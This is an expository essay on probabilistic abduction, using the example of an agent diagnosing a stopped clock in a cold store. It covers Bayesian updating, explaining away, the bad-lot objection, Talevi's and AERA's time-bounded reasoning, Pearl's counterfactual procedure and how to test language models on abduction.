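The prior, P(cause), is the probability of the cause before the agent saw the evidence. The likelihood, P(evidence | cause), is the probability of the evidence if the cause is true. The posterior, P(cause | evidence), is the probability of the cause given the evidence. To compare several causes, the agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of all the products.

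Suppose that in any given hour a clock fault has a probability of 0.0020, a blown fuse 0.0010 and a power cut 0.0005. Each is certain to stop the clock, and we assume for now that exactly one has happened. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood of 1 leaves it unchanged. The priors add up to 0.0035, so the posteriors are 57% for a clock fault, 29% for a blown fuse and 14% for a power cut.

The agent should check for a power cut even though the most likely cause is harmless. If a power cut would ruin stock worth 10,000, doing nothing carries an expected loss of about 1,430. Reading the mains meter costs 5 and would show whether the power is off, so the check is clearly worth making if the agent can still save the stock. In an ordinary hour with the clock running, the chance of a power cut is only 0.0005, so the expected loss is 5 and the same check would only break even.

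The agent then notices that the corridor light, which is not on the office fuse, is dark. A power cut would certainly put it out. Under the other two causes, it would be dark only by coincidence, with a probability of 0.01. The products become 0.00002 for the clock fault, 0.00001 for the fuse and 0.0005 for the power cut, so the probability of a power cut rises to 94%.

But the agent has overlooked a possible cause. Electricians sometimes switch off the office circuits for repairs, which has a prior probability of 0.0005. This always stops the clock, darkens the corridor light half the time and never affects the compressor. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the observations gives 0.00025, and once the agent includes this cause, the probability of a power cut falls to 64%.

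| Cause | Prior | Clock stopped | Light dark too | Electrician added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock fault | 0.0020 | 57% | 4% | 3% |
| Office fuse | 0.0010 | 29% | 2% | 1% |
| Power cut | 0.0005 | 14% | 94% | 64% |
| Electrician | 0.0005 | – | – | 32% |

If the agent had added the electrician to its list of causes before it observed the light, the probability of the power cut would have dropped only from 14% to 12.5%. Omitting the electrician became serious when the light nearly ruled out every listed cause except the power cut.

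### What different rules would choose

An agent that always picks the most probable cause chooses the clock fault at first and the power cut after it observes the light. But dividing a cause more finely can change which cause the agent picks, as with the power cut that could have come from a storm, a cable or a substation. If the agent divides the clock fault into a worn motor (0.0008), a loose plug (0.0007) and a cleaner who unplugged the clock (0.0005), it will choose the blown fuse (0.0010), which is more probable than any one of these.

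Nevin Climenhaga raised a similar problem for choosing the best explanation. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, suggests choosing among the most detailed hypotheses and drawing any broader conclusions from the one chosen. If "best" means "most probable", that would be a mistake here, because the agent would pick the fuse and conclude that the clock works. To protect the stock, the agent only needs to compare the total probability of a power cut with that of everything else.

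Another rule is to choose the explanation that makes the fewest assumptions. This rule can't decide among the three causes of the stopped clock, since each is a single assumption. If the light is also dark, the rule favours a power cut, which explains both observations, over a clock fault plus a dead bulb. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but only because power cuts are common enough. If the building had a second mains supply and the prior for a power cut were 0.00001, a clock fault with a coincidentally dark light would be twice as probable as a power cut, even though the power cut would still need only one assumption.

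Counting assumptions is a safe way to compare two explanations when one contains the other. "Power cut and dead bulb" can't be more probable than "power cut". But Thagard and Shelley point out that competing explanations often make different numbers of assumptions without one containing the other, as in the choice between the power cut and the two coincidences. Dellsén argues that whether simpler explanations are likelier depends on the subject, and cites Francis Crick's warning that the preference for simplicity can be dangerous in biology. People may also rely on simplicity too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which participants sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. An agent that learned from human judgements might make the same mistake.

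Coherence offers a way to compare causes without probabilities. Thagard's *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (1997) sets out seven principles of coherence. In outline, a hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with any other hypotheses that help explain it, but the more of these it needs, the weaker the coherence. Observations have some credibility of their own. Hypotheses conflict if they contradict each other or separately explain the same thing. Similar explanations of similar facts support each other. Whether to accept a proposition depends on how well it fits with all the others.

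Thagard's program ECHO represents each proposition as a unit with an activation *a* between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Links between units that cohere have a weight of 0.04, and links between units that conflict have a weight of −0.06. A special unit, fixed at 1, supports the observations. In each cycle, the program multiplies the activation of each of a unit's neighbours by the weight of the link and adds up the results to get *n*. The unit's new activation is

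0.95*a* + *n*(1 − *a*) if *n* is positive

0.95*a* + *n*(*a* + 1) otherwise

When the stopped clock is the only observation, the three causes have identical links, so they all settle at about 0.12. ECHO can't use the fact that clock faults are four times as common as power cuts. When we add the dark light, with a dead bulb as another possible explanation for it, the power cut settles at about 0.58, the clock fault and the fuse at −0.12, and the bulb at −0.22. ECHO correctly favours the cause that explains more. But if we add the electrician as an explanation of both observations, the electrician ties with the power cut, because ECHO's input includes only whether a cause explains something, not how often. Under Bayes' rule, the power cut is twice as likely as the electrician.

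Thagard's main argument for ECHO is that the probabilities are often unavailable. ECHO's model of the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy contains 143 propositions. A Bayesian network built from the same input would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and ECHO's links could supply only 469 of them. This is a good reason to use coherence for scientific revolutions, where nobody knows the frequencies. But an agent that has a building's maintenance records should use them, because they show how often fuses blow.

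### Should a good explanation earn extra probability?

Philosophers who defend inference to the best explanation disagree about what makes an explanation best. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, quotes Peter Lipton's view that the likeliest explanation is the "loveliest", the one that would provide the deepest understanding if true. A power cut that accounts for both the clock and the light is lovelier than two coincidences, and in this building it is also more probable. For the clock alone, all three causes explain the stoppage equally well and differ only in how common they are, so comparing their loveliness does not help choose among them.

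Igor Douven defends a rule that gives the best explanation a bonus. The agent multiplies each cause's current probability by its likelihood, adds a fixed amount *b* to the product for the best explanation, and divides each result by the new total. Suppose the agent uses ordinary Bayesian updating for the clock and then applies a bonus of 0.05 when it sees the dark light. The probability of the power cut rises to 96% instead of 94%. If the electrician is also a candidate cause, the probability of the power cut is 71% instead of 64%.

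Bas van Fraassen objects that an agent with such a rule will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Before the agent looks at the light, it thinks that if the light is dark, a ticket paying 1,000 for a power cut will be worth 943. A bookmaker buys one from it at that price, with the sale void if the light is on. The bookmaker also sells it a bet that pays 14 if the light is dark, for the fair price of about 2. If the light is dark, the bonus makes the agent value the ticket at 957, so it buys the ticket back at that price. It loses 14 on the ticket and wins 14 on the bet. If the light is on, the ticket sale is void and the bet pays nothing. In both cases, the agent loses the roughly 2 it paid for the bet.

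Douven replies that agents rarely meet such bookmakers and that the bonus's benefits may outweigh the risk. In computer simulations, agents tossed a coin repeatedly to discover its bias. Those that used the bonus became confident of the true bias much faster than Bayesian agents, but more often gave high probabilities to false hypotheses. Dellsén doubts that the results extend to harder cases, where the best explanation is less clear and further evidence is expensive to collect.

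In the cold store example, the bonus seems to count the same thing twice, because the likelihoods of 1 and 0.01 already reflect how much better the power cut explains the dark light. Explanatory judgements are more useful when the agent lacks these numbers. Dellsén and several others treat such judgements as a rough way to estimate what Bayes' rule would give, which seems the most sensible use of them for an agent with limited time.

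### The best of a bad lot

The electrician is a small example of van Fraassen's bad-lot objection. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, 1997) argues that even if the best explanation were usually true, we would need a further premise before trusting our choice, because we can choose only from the explanations we have come up with. Scientists have often not thought of the true explanation. Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a false theory of heredity before anyone had proposed that chromosomes carry it.

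Lipton replied that anyone who can rank theories reliably must have mostly true background beliefs. He argued that scientists acquired those beliefs by the same method, so they must also be good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers that people can rank theories correctly on the evidence they have even if some of their background beliefs are false. Geologists once ranked fixed continents above continental drift because their evidence suggested that continents couldn't move fast enough. Likewise, the agent ranked its three causes correctly but left out the electrician.

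Lipton also suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true, but "no power cut" doesn't explain why the clock stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that, for a similar reason, the catch-all "some other cause" is hard to score. An agent can partly overcome this by keeping records. If one in eight of its past investigations of stopped clocks ended with a cause that wasn't on its list, it can give "something else" a prior of 0.0005, an eighth of the new total of 0.0040. It can also check how often the corridor light was dark in those cases. These estimates will be rough, but leaving the hypothesis out would give it a probability of zero, even though the agent has found unlisted causes before.

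Jonah Schupbach argues that the bad lot objection points to bad input, not a flaw in inference to the best explanation, since even valid deduction can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Dellsén responds with a case in which all the premises are true. You hear scratching and little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. The only explanations you consider are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is very improbable, since a mouse you haven't thought of is a much more likely cause. This response seems convincing, because valid deduction can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

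Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton require the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. This requirement wouldn't have helped the agent, because a power cut at 94% would pass most thresholds. Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than the others on the list. A comparative conclusion like this still holds after the discovery of the electrician, because the power cut is still 25 times as probable as the clock fault. But the agent can't decide whether to protect the stock without some idea of how probable the power cut is overall.

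In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) allows inference to the best explanation only when the reasoner has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. Dellsén similarly recommends first spending time gathering evidence and looking for better explanations, because each failed attempt to find one makes it more plausible that none exists.

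An agent whose stock will be too warm in two hours may have to act before then. Causes missing from its original list affect its decision less than its beliefs. Suppose it can save the stock by starting a generator at a cost of 300, which is worthwhile if the probability of a power cut is above 3%. After the agent sees the dark light, the missing causes would together need more than 60 times the electrician's weight to bring that probability below 3%.

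### When evidence for one cause lowers belief in another

So far we have assumed that exactly one cause is present, so finding a blown fuse would rule out a power cut by definition. Suppose instead that the three causes are independent and can occur together. Given the stopped clock, the probability of a power cut is still 14%. If the agent then finds that the fuse has blown, the probability drops to 0.05%, the same as in any ordinary hour. The blown fuse is enough to explain the stopped clock, so the clock is no longer evidence of a power cut.

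This pattern is called explaining away. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, illustrate it with a wet pavement, which makes both rain and a running sprinkler more likely. If we then see that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely again. They note that systems built from separate if-then rules have particular trouble with explaining away. A rule such as "if the clock has stopped, suspect a power cut" still applies after the agent has found the fuse, unless someone has written an exception.

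Evidence for one cause can also raise belief in another. Suppose the clock has a backup battery, so a power cut stops the clock only if the battery is flat, which it is 10% of the time. Ignoring the fuse, the probability of a power cut when the clock stops is about 2.5%, because a clock fault is much more likely. If the agent then finds that the battery is flat, the probability of a power cut rises to 20%.

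Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, give a general analysis of when each pattern occurs. For two causes *A* and *B* that were independent before the agent observed their effect *E*, confirming one lowers belief in the other if

P(*E* | both) × P(*E* | neither) < P(*E* | only *A*) × P(*E* | only *B*)

and raises it if the inequality is reversed. A fuse and a power cut can each stop the clock alone, which makes the right side large. A flat battery and a power cut have to occur together, which makes it small.

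The causes may not be independent to begin with. If half of all power cuts come with a surge that blows the office fuse, finding a blown fuse raises the probability of a power cut from 14% to 20%. An agent that assumed the fuse explained the clock would dismiss the power cut just when it had become more likely. Before dismissing a cause, the agent should check whether its models contain anything that could have produced both that cause and the one it has accepted.

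### Committing to one cause or keeping several

Considering several causes at once takes work because the agent has to predict the consequences of each. Pearl and Russell use the term "plain beliefs" for statements that people tend to accept as "true for all practical purposes" in everyday decisions and retract if necessary. An agent can also adopt plain beliefs, as long as it keeps the probabilities behind them.

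If the agent settles on the clock fault and sets the probabilities of the other causes to zero, Bayes' rule can never raise them, because zero times any likelihood is zero. When the agent then sees that the light is off, it has to treat this as a coincidence. If it had kept the 14% probability of a power cut, the same observation would have raised that probability to 94%.

As a compromise when several explanations are plausible, Dellsén proposes accepting only what the best few have in common. For example, the leading hypotheses about the origin of life agree that a nucleic acid came first but disagree about which one. In the cold store, once the electrician is on the list of candidate causes, the two leading explanations of the stopped clock and dark light both imply that the clock itself works. The agent can accept that with 97% confidence and needn't send anyone to repair the clock.

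The compromise can fail when an unlikely cause would lead to a large loss. After the clock stops, the two most probable causes are a clock fault and a blown fuse. Both imply that the compressor is running, but an agent that accepted this would ignore the 14% chance of losing the stock. Dellsén lets the number of explanations that must agree vary with the stakes. If the agent can keep only a few causes, it can rank them by probability times potential loss, which would put the power cut first.

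An agent can safely commit to an action once every cause it still considers plausible requires that action. If a power cut and a broken compressor would both require moving the stock to another store, the agent can start moving it before it knows which has happened.

### Choosing the next observation

Suppose the clock has just stopped and the agent hasn't yet looked at the corridor light. It could plug a lamp into the clock's socket to find out whether the clock is at fault, read the mains meter to find out whether there is a power cut, or look at the light.

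One way to choose is by expected information. The agent's uncertainty, or entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the causes and *p* is the probability of each. With the original three causes it is 1.38 bits. For each possible observation, the agent calculates what the entropy would be after each result and averages these figures, weighting each result by its probability. The expected information is the average reduction.

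The other way is by expected value, which is how much the agent expects to save by looking before it acts. If it has to act at once, its best choice is to start the generator for 300, since doing nothing carries an expected loss of about 1,430. If it reads the meter first, it starts the generator only if the power is off, which has a one in seven chance, so its expected cost falls to 43, a saving of 257.

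| Observation | Expected information | Expected saving before the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|
| Plug a lamp into the clock's socket | 0.99 bits | 171 |
| Read the mains meter | 0.59 bits | 257 |
| Look at the corridor light | 0.54 bits | 255 |

Testing the lamp provides the most information because it divides the causes most evenly, but it has the lowest expected value. Much of the information is about whether the clock is broken, which doesn't affect the stock. If the lamp stays dark, the agent still can't tell a blown fuse from a power cut and has to start the generator. Expected information is a reasonable guide when the agent doesn't yet know what decision the diagnosis is for, but once it knows, it should use expected value.

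Reading the meter costs 5, so if looking at the light is free, the agent should do that first. If the light is on, there is no power cut and the agent can stop. If the light is off, the agent must decide whether to read the meter too. If it trusts its list of three causes, the reading saves an expected 17 by avoiding the generator in the 6% of cases when the power is on. If the list also includes the electrician, the reading is worth 108. So an agent that is too sure its list is complete will also make too few checks.

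These calculations look only one step ahead, and they can undervalue observations that are useful only in combination. They also leave out how long each observation takes. A check that takes three hours is useless if the stock will be too warm in two. The agent should stop looking when no result it could get in time would change what it does.

### How to recognize a bad choice

An agent can fix on its first hypothesis and reinterpret later evidence to fit. For example, it might blame the clock, then add a dead bulb when it sees that the light is out and a worn motor when it finds the compressor silent. One sign of this error is a growing list of separate explanations. Another is a conclusion that depends on the order of the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the power cut a probability of 94% whether the agent notices the clock or the light first, so a tester can present the same facts in different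 orders and compare the answers. Researchers have also measured how often language models fail to revise a hypothesis.

An agent that ignores base rates, meaning how common each cause is, gives each of the three causes of the stopped clock a prior probability of one third. After it sees the dark light, it puts the probability of a power cut at 98%, which is close enough to the correct 94% that nobody may notice the error. In the building with the second mains supply, where the prior probability of a power cut is 0.00001, the agent still gives 98%, but the correct figure is 25%. A tester can detect the error by changing how common the causes are and checking whether the agent's answers change. The error also shows in the agent's records, where it diagnoses rare causes much more often than anyone finds them.

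Some agents cannot consider causes outside a fixed list. Harvey Mudd College's *Probabilistic Abduction* (2021) notes that a standard machine-learning classifier can only choose from a fixed set of labels, so it gives the best available explanation even when a better one exists. Suppose the agent has only its original three causes, sees the stopped clock and the dark light, and then finds the compressor running. The running compressor rules out a power cut, so the agent divides the remaining probability between the other two causes and assigns 67% to a clock fault. If the list had included the electrician, the agent would have assigned 89% to the electrician and 7% to the clock fault.

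The 67% doesn't show whether a cause is missing, because the probabilities of the listed causes always add up to 100%, however badly those causes fit the observations. The agent should also check how probable its list made the observations. Given a stopped clock, the probability of finding the light dark and the compressor running was less than 1% under the three causes together. When that probability is so low, and other results would have been much more probable, the agent should suspect that a cause is missing and search for it.

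## Joining prediction and explanation under a time limit

When the office clock stops, the agent can't tell in advance whether this matters because of its effects or its cause. It has to predict the effects and infer the cause in time to save the stock.

### Searching from both ends

Suppose a chain of six models connects a datum to a goal, and the agent has ten models to choose from at every step. If it starts from the datum and tries every model at each step, it will reach 10⁶, or 1,000,000, end points. If it uses bidirectional search, taking three steps forward from the datum and three steps backward from the goal, it will reach only 10³ + 10³, or 2,000, end points, and the two halves of the chain will meet in the middle.

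The agent needs models it can run both forward and backward, and a goal specific enough to reason back from. It also has to index the end points of one search so that it can look up each new end point from the other. Comparing every pair instead would take 1,000 × 1,000 comparisons and save no work. Finally, the agent has to recognize when different descriptions match. For example, the forward search might produce "5.12 °C at two o'clock", while the backward search produces "above 5 °C at any time before the morning delivery".

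The forward and backward searches needn't be the same length. If each backward step has 30 possible models and each forward step has ten, three steps each way lead to 28,000 end points, but four steps forward and two backward lead to only 10,900. The agent can find this division by always extending the search whose next step takes less computation.

The figure of a million also counts chains, and many chains pass through the same states. If the agent's models mention only 5,000 states and it remembers which ones it has visited, a search from one end needs to visit at most 5,000. The saving is therefore largest when the states include quantities and times, because there are then far more states.

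An agent's goals usually change less often than its data. It can work backward from its goals when nothing urgent is happening and store the results, so that it has to work out only 1,000 end points for each new datum instead of 2,000. It has to update the stored results whenever the relevant models change.

### Where a link changes direction

The clock and the warm store share only a common cause, the power cut, so a forward search from the clock never meets a backward search from the store. The two searches meet at the power cut only if both run backward. The path linking them then runs from the clock back to the power cut and forward to the store.

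The agent therefore needs to search forward and backward from the datum, and backward from the goal. If the search from the goal meets the forward search, the datum leads to the goal state. If it meets the backward search from the datum, the datum and the goal state have a common cause.

Allowing for the turn makes the search larger. In a six-step link, the turn can come after zero to six backward steps. If there are ten models in each direction, a search from the datum alone has seven million end points. A search from both ends has about 8,000, because each three-step half can take four forms.

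An agent can reason backward to a common cause and then forward to its other effects, but it must be careful about reasoning forward to a common effect and then backward to another cause. Suppose it learns that the corridor bulb has burnt out. It could reason forward to a dark corridor, backward from the darkness to a power cut, and forward again to a stopped compressor. Each step uses a correct model, but a burnt-out bulb is no evidence of a power cut.

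Talevi suggests using Pearl's d-separation criterion when looking for causes and consequences. Given what the agent already knows, a path between two variables is blocked in either of these cases:

- The path passes along a causal chain, or through a common cause, whose middle variable the agent already knows.
- The path passes through a common effect, and the agent has observed neither that effect nor anything it leads to.

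If the agent has just read the meter and knows that the power is on, the first condition blocks the path from the clock to the store. If nobody has looked at the corridor, the second condition blocks the path from the bulb to the power cut. If the agent has seen that the corridor is dark, that path is open, and learning that the bulb has burnt out makes a power cut less likely, because the bulb explains the darkness.

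### Chains the agent can put down and pick up again

Talevi's procedure lets the agent stop at any point without losing its work. An unfinished chain has a head (the datum or a goal), a body of models, and a tail (the last thing the agent reached). If the agent runs out of time, it stores the chain and later continues from the tail as if that were a new datum. For example, if an alarm interrupts the agent just after it has traced the clock to a power cut, it can continue from the power cut instead of starting again from the clock.

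This resembles an anytime algorithm, which the textbook section *Agent Design Space* defines as one that can produce its current best solution at any time and whose solutions improve as it runs. But an unfinished chain is less useful than an approximate solution, because an agent that stops at "power cut" hasn't yet concluded that it should start the generator.

To extend a chain, the agent collects the models causally related to the chain's tail and adds the most relevant one. Talevi introduced this rule because trying every one-step chain, then every two-step chain and so on quickly becomes too slow. The agent stops when it runs out of resources or has enough relevant chains. It also stops if it has found the best chains its knowledge allows, and in that case it waits until its models change.

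If a model in a complete chain becomes too unreliable, or the agent deletes it, the agent can no longer act on the chain, but it can still use the pieces on either side of that model. Suppose an electrician moves the compressor to a separate supply, so that power cuts no longer stop it. The agent keeps the piece from the clock to the power cut and the piece from the stopped compressor to the warm store, and looks for another way to join them. Perhaps a power cut still stops the fan that cools the compressor, so the compressor overheats and stops. An unfinished chain has only one fixed end, so the agent discards the failed model and everything after it.

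An agent that checks each model separately can accept an unreliable chain. Ten models with a reliability of 0.9 would all pass a threshold of 0.8, but multiplying their reliabilities, as in the earlier forecasts, gives 0.35. Thórisson and Talevi use a chain's weakest link to judge how well the chain is grounded, which would give this one 0.9. The agent should also set a minimum reliability for the whole chain.

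Talevi ranks complete chains by the formula

relevance of chain = (sum of models' relevance × importance of goal) / (number of models × total number of variables)

The sum divided by the number of models is their average relevance, so the score is that average times the goal's importance, divided by the number of variables. For example, a chain of two models with four variables and a chain of five models with ten variables might both have an average relevance of 0.7. If the short chain leads to a goal of importance 1 and the long chain to a goal of importance 2, they score 0.175 and 0.14, so the agent would rank the short chain first even though its goal is less important.

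Talevi penalizes long chains because they take more computing and are more likely to lose a model. But the computing needed to run a few more models doesn't depend on how valuable the stock is. Subtracting a penalty for that computing would represent it better than dividing by the number of variables.

### Deciding what to work on first

The agent's reasoning takes time too. Thórisson and Talevi treat "now" as the whole interval from when the agent receives a datum to when it has a plan. If the store will pass 5 °C in 114 minutes and the generator takes ten minutes to start, the agent must have a plan within 104 minutes. It must base that plan on what the temperature will be when it acts, not what it was when the clock stopped.

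Talevi takes the relevance of individual models from Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2015), in *Anytime Bounded Rationality*. They start with the inputs waiting for the agent's attention, such as observations, predictions and goals. Each input *x* has a likelihood and a deadline, and its time horizon is the time left before the deadline, or zero if the deadline has passed. Then

urgency(*x*) = 1 − horizon(*x*) / (longest horizon + *U*)

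tending value(*x*) = urgency(*x*) × likelihood(*x*)

The longest horizon is taken across all inputs in the system, and *U* is a constant that keeps every urgency above zero. The tending value measures how much the agent should want to deal with the input now.

Suppose the agent has two predictions. One has a horizon of 10 seconds and a likelihood of 0.3, and the other has a horizon of 100 seconds and a likelihood of 0.9. With *U* set to 10, the calculation is

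| Horizon | Urgency | Likelihood | Tending value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 − 10/110 = 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 100 seconds | 1 − 100/110 = 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The agent deals with the less likely prediction first because it has so little time left to do so.

For a goal, the formula replaces likelihood with a quantity called effort. A goal is worth less of the agent's time the more confidently the agent predicts that it will be met anyway.

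A model's relevance is the highest tending value among its current inferences, divided by the highest tending value among all models' current inferences. The agent calculates relevance separately for predictions and goals. If the two predictions above came from different models and no other model's prediction had a higher tending value, the models' relevances would be 1 and 0.3. A model with no current inferences gets the lowest relevance of any model, so it still has some chance of running. To decide which model to run on which input, the agent gives each pair a priority, which is the model's relevance multiplied by the input's tending value. For the second model and the first prediction, the priority would be 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.08.

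### What the ranking can miss

An unrelated task can reverse the order of the two predictions. Suppose the agent also has an input with a horizon of 1,000 seconds. The urgencies of the first two become 0.99 and 0.90, and their tending values become 0.30 and 0.81, so the second prediction now comes first. With *U* at 10, the order reverses once the longest horizon exceeds 135 seconds.

If the agent has a maintenance visit to plan for next month, a two-hour deadline and a two-minute deadline both have urgencies above 0.99, so likelihood almost entirely decides the order. It would be safer to compare the time left before each deadline with the time a response would take, since that doesn't depend on the agent's other tasks.

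The ranking can also lead the agent to miss an unlikely cause with serious consequences. In the earlier calculation, a clock fault had a probability of 57%, a blown fuse 29% and a power cut 14%. If all three have the same deadline, the clock fault has the highest tending value. The agent extends that chain, finds that it leads to the minor goal of keeping the equipment repaired, and may decide that it has found enough. If it stops there, it never traces the effect of a power cut on the stock, where the expected loss was 1,430.

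Nivel and colleagues let designers give an agent's top-level goals different likelihoods, so the stakes can affect how the agent ranks its goals. But the tending value of a prediction doesn't include the size of the loss.

The backward search from the goal can solve this problem. If the agent has already stored the states that would endanger the stock, it can look up all three causes among them before choosing which to extend. It will find the power cut there and can rank it by its probability times the potential loss. This works only if the search went back far enough to include power cuts.

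Without such a list, the agent has to estimate a model's relevance before it knows whether the model leads to a goal. A model may look irrelevant until the last step connects it to the goal. If the agent keeps the candidates it passes over, a bad estimate will slow the search but won't remove the right answer. The agent can also give one extension in ten to a random waiting candidate. This safeguard is slow, because with 20 candidates waiting, it would take an average of 200 extensions to reach any particular one.

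Limited memory creates a similar risk. When Nivel and colleagues' system predicts that it will run short of memory, it deletes the jobs with the lowest priority, the inputs that have gone longest without helping to achieve a goal, and unreliable models that haven't succeeded recently. If an agent has seen only one power cut, two years ago, its model of power cuts would have a perfect record but a reliability of only 0.5, so the system would probably delete it. A builder could prevent this by protecting any model that helps predict a large loss.

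Ranking doesn't help if the true cause isn't in the agent's models. Assuming for simplicity that an agent completes a task instantly once it has a solution, Talevi expects it to spend nearly all its time on a new task without any chain to its goals. The thesis therefore recommends generating hypotheses in parallel with the search, but doesn't explain how. A builder still has to decide how long the agent should search its existing models before it forms a new hypothesis.

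### AERA and the interview

Nivel and colleagues' formulas control a working system called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). AERA starts with a small amount of hand-written knowledge, called a seed, and learns further models from experience. It runs its models forward from observations to make predictions and backward from goals to find commands it can carry out. It does both at once, so new predictions can change a plan while AERA is still making it.

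AERA first simulates its goals instead of pursuing them. When the first deadline in a plan approaches, it checks whether the plan would make it fail at a goal it has already committed to. If not, it commits to the plan. Otherwise, it commits only if the plan serves a more important goal. It keeps simulating rejected plans in case circumstances change. To limit scheduling time, it updates the priorities of only a fixed number of jobs at a time.

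The main test in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) had an AERA agent called S1 learn to conduct an interview by watching two people, who appeared as avatars in a simulated video conference. S1 received their movements, their words and the pitch of their voices. Its seed included basic commands, categories for what it perceived, and goals such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you".

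In the first experiment, one person asked another to move coloured blocks around a table. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, and then took either role without error. It learned to match "there" with a pointing gesture and "it" with the object under discussion.

The second experiment was an interview about recycling objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper. The vocabulary had 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. It watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues inspected videos of S1 in both roles and again found no errors. They also compared the timing of speech and gestures. Simple patterns, such as a question followed by an answer, were similar with and without S1, but the two people produced more complex patterns when talking to each other.

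S1 also handled a situation it hadn't seen. It had watched an interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview to meet a time limit. When a person deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, S1 predicted that the interview would run over, so it interrupted early. This is good evidence that it could use a prediction to change its plan.

The absence of errors is limited evidence of S1's reliability. S1 watched two of its developers and was then tested with one of them. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues report in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* that the test videos for the second experiment lasted about 15 minutes. At the pace of the interviews S1 watched, that is about 100 turns. An agent that made mistakes in 3% of its turns would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100.

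The interviews also didn't separately test whether S1 could infer hidden causes. S1 could see or hear the words and gestures it had to respond to. Nivel and colleagues credit it with anticipating people's intentions, which are hidden, but it could have done so by learning which words and gestures usually follow which. A direct test would give S1 an event that doesn't affect its goal but shares an unseen cause with something that does. For example, a failed connection might freeze the other avatar and also block S1's next question. To pass, S1 would have to restore the connection before asking.

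The 2015 paper leaves out the same step. When an AERA agent observes an effect without its cause, it can produce an "assumption" about the cause. Nivel and colleagues mention this but don't discuss it further, and their relevance formula covers only predictions and goals. They also don't report how S1 performs with less computing power, which would have tested the scheduling directly.

By 2024, Thórisson and Talevi could point to a "rudimentary implementation" in AERA of their theory of meaning, which does include abduction.

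### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's procedure for working out what would have happened if something had been different also joins explanation to prediction. Its three steps are abduction, action and prediction.

Suppose a power cut left the store without cooling for three hours, and its temperature rose from 3 °C to 6.6 °C. The agent wants to know whether the stock would have stayed within 5 °C if the generator had started after an hour and three quarters. For a simple model, it uses

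final temperature = 3 + *r* × *h*

where *h* is the number of hours without cooling and *r* is the rate of warming. The rate is usually 1 °C an hour but varies with things the agent didn't measure, such as how well the door was sealed.

1. **Abduction.** The agent uses what happened to infer what it couldn't observe. Since 6.6 = 3 + 3*r*, the rate that day was 1.2 °C an hour.
2. **Action.** It changes the model to include the action it is asking about. Instead of letting the length of the power cut determine *h*, it sets *h* to 1.75. It leaves *r* at 1.2, because starting the generator wouldn't have changed the door seal.
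3. **Prediction.** It runs the changed model forward and gets 3 + 1.2 × 1.75 = 5.1 °C.

The stock would still have become slightly too warm. If the agent had skipped the first step and used the usual rate, it would have calculated 4.75 °C and wrongly concluded that the generator would have been early enough.

While the generator is running, a working compressor is no longer evidence that the mains is on. The agent therefore has to interpret its earlier observations using the model it had when it made them, and only then change the model.

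The same steps apply when the agent can't identify the cause with certainty. After the clock stops, the agent uses abduction to assign a 14% probability to a power cut. It then adds the generator to its model and predicts the temperature both with and without a power cut, weighting the results by their probabilities.

Pearl's procedure takes the equations as given and sets no deadline. The abduction step alone can be too slow for a large model, for the same reasons that finding the most probable explanation is hard. Talevi's procedure and AERA's scheduling offer ways to proceed in that case, but they don't guarantee the right answer. A builder can test either of these faster methods on small problems where Pearl's procedure gives an exact answer.

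### When knowledge and time are always short

Pei Wang, who developed the reasoning system NARS, assumes that an agent never has enough knowledge or resources for its task. In 1995, Wang defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment under those conditions. Talevi and the developers of AERA adopted Wang's assumption, so their agents keep unfinished chains, treat every conclusion as open to revision and weigh one line of reasoning against another. Nivel and colleagues accept that such a system can offer only its best effort, not optimal behaviour.

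*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) also rejects perfect rationality as a standard, because no real machine can meet it, but keeps the idea of an optimum. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. For the cold store, a program that looks up a short list of dangers in a second might be better by this standard than one that calculates exact probabilities in three hours. To find out which is better, a designer would have to know how often each kind of event occurs there, and Wang assumes that nobody knows enough about that in advance.

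If the standard is "best effort", a builder can blame any failure on a shortage of time or knowledge, but can still measure what the agent does with more of either. One test is to give the agent the same set of problems with limits of one second, ten seconds and 100 seconds and record how much stock it loses. If the losses barely fall as the limit rises, the agent is probably spending the extra time on the wrong chains. The problems should include some in which the decisive cause is rare, because a ranking that ignores the size of a loss can do well on all the others.

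## Testing language models on deduction and abduction

A builder can read the models that AERA stores. A language model's knowledge of causes is spread across billions of numerical weights, so a builder mostly has to run tests to find out how well it predicts outcomes and how well it infers causes. Comparing the two abilities is fair only if both tests cover the same material. A model that can predict what a power cut does to a cold store but can't explain a fault in a steelworks may just know less about steel.

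A test should also score generation (thinking of causes) separately from selection (choosing among them). It should accept any explanation that fits the evidence, not only the one its designers had in mind. It should present some of the evidence in stages, so that the model has to revise its conclusions. Each of the main studies meets some of these conditions.

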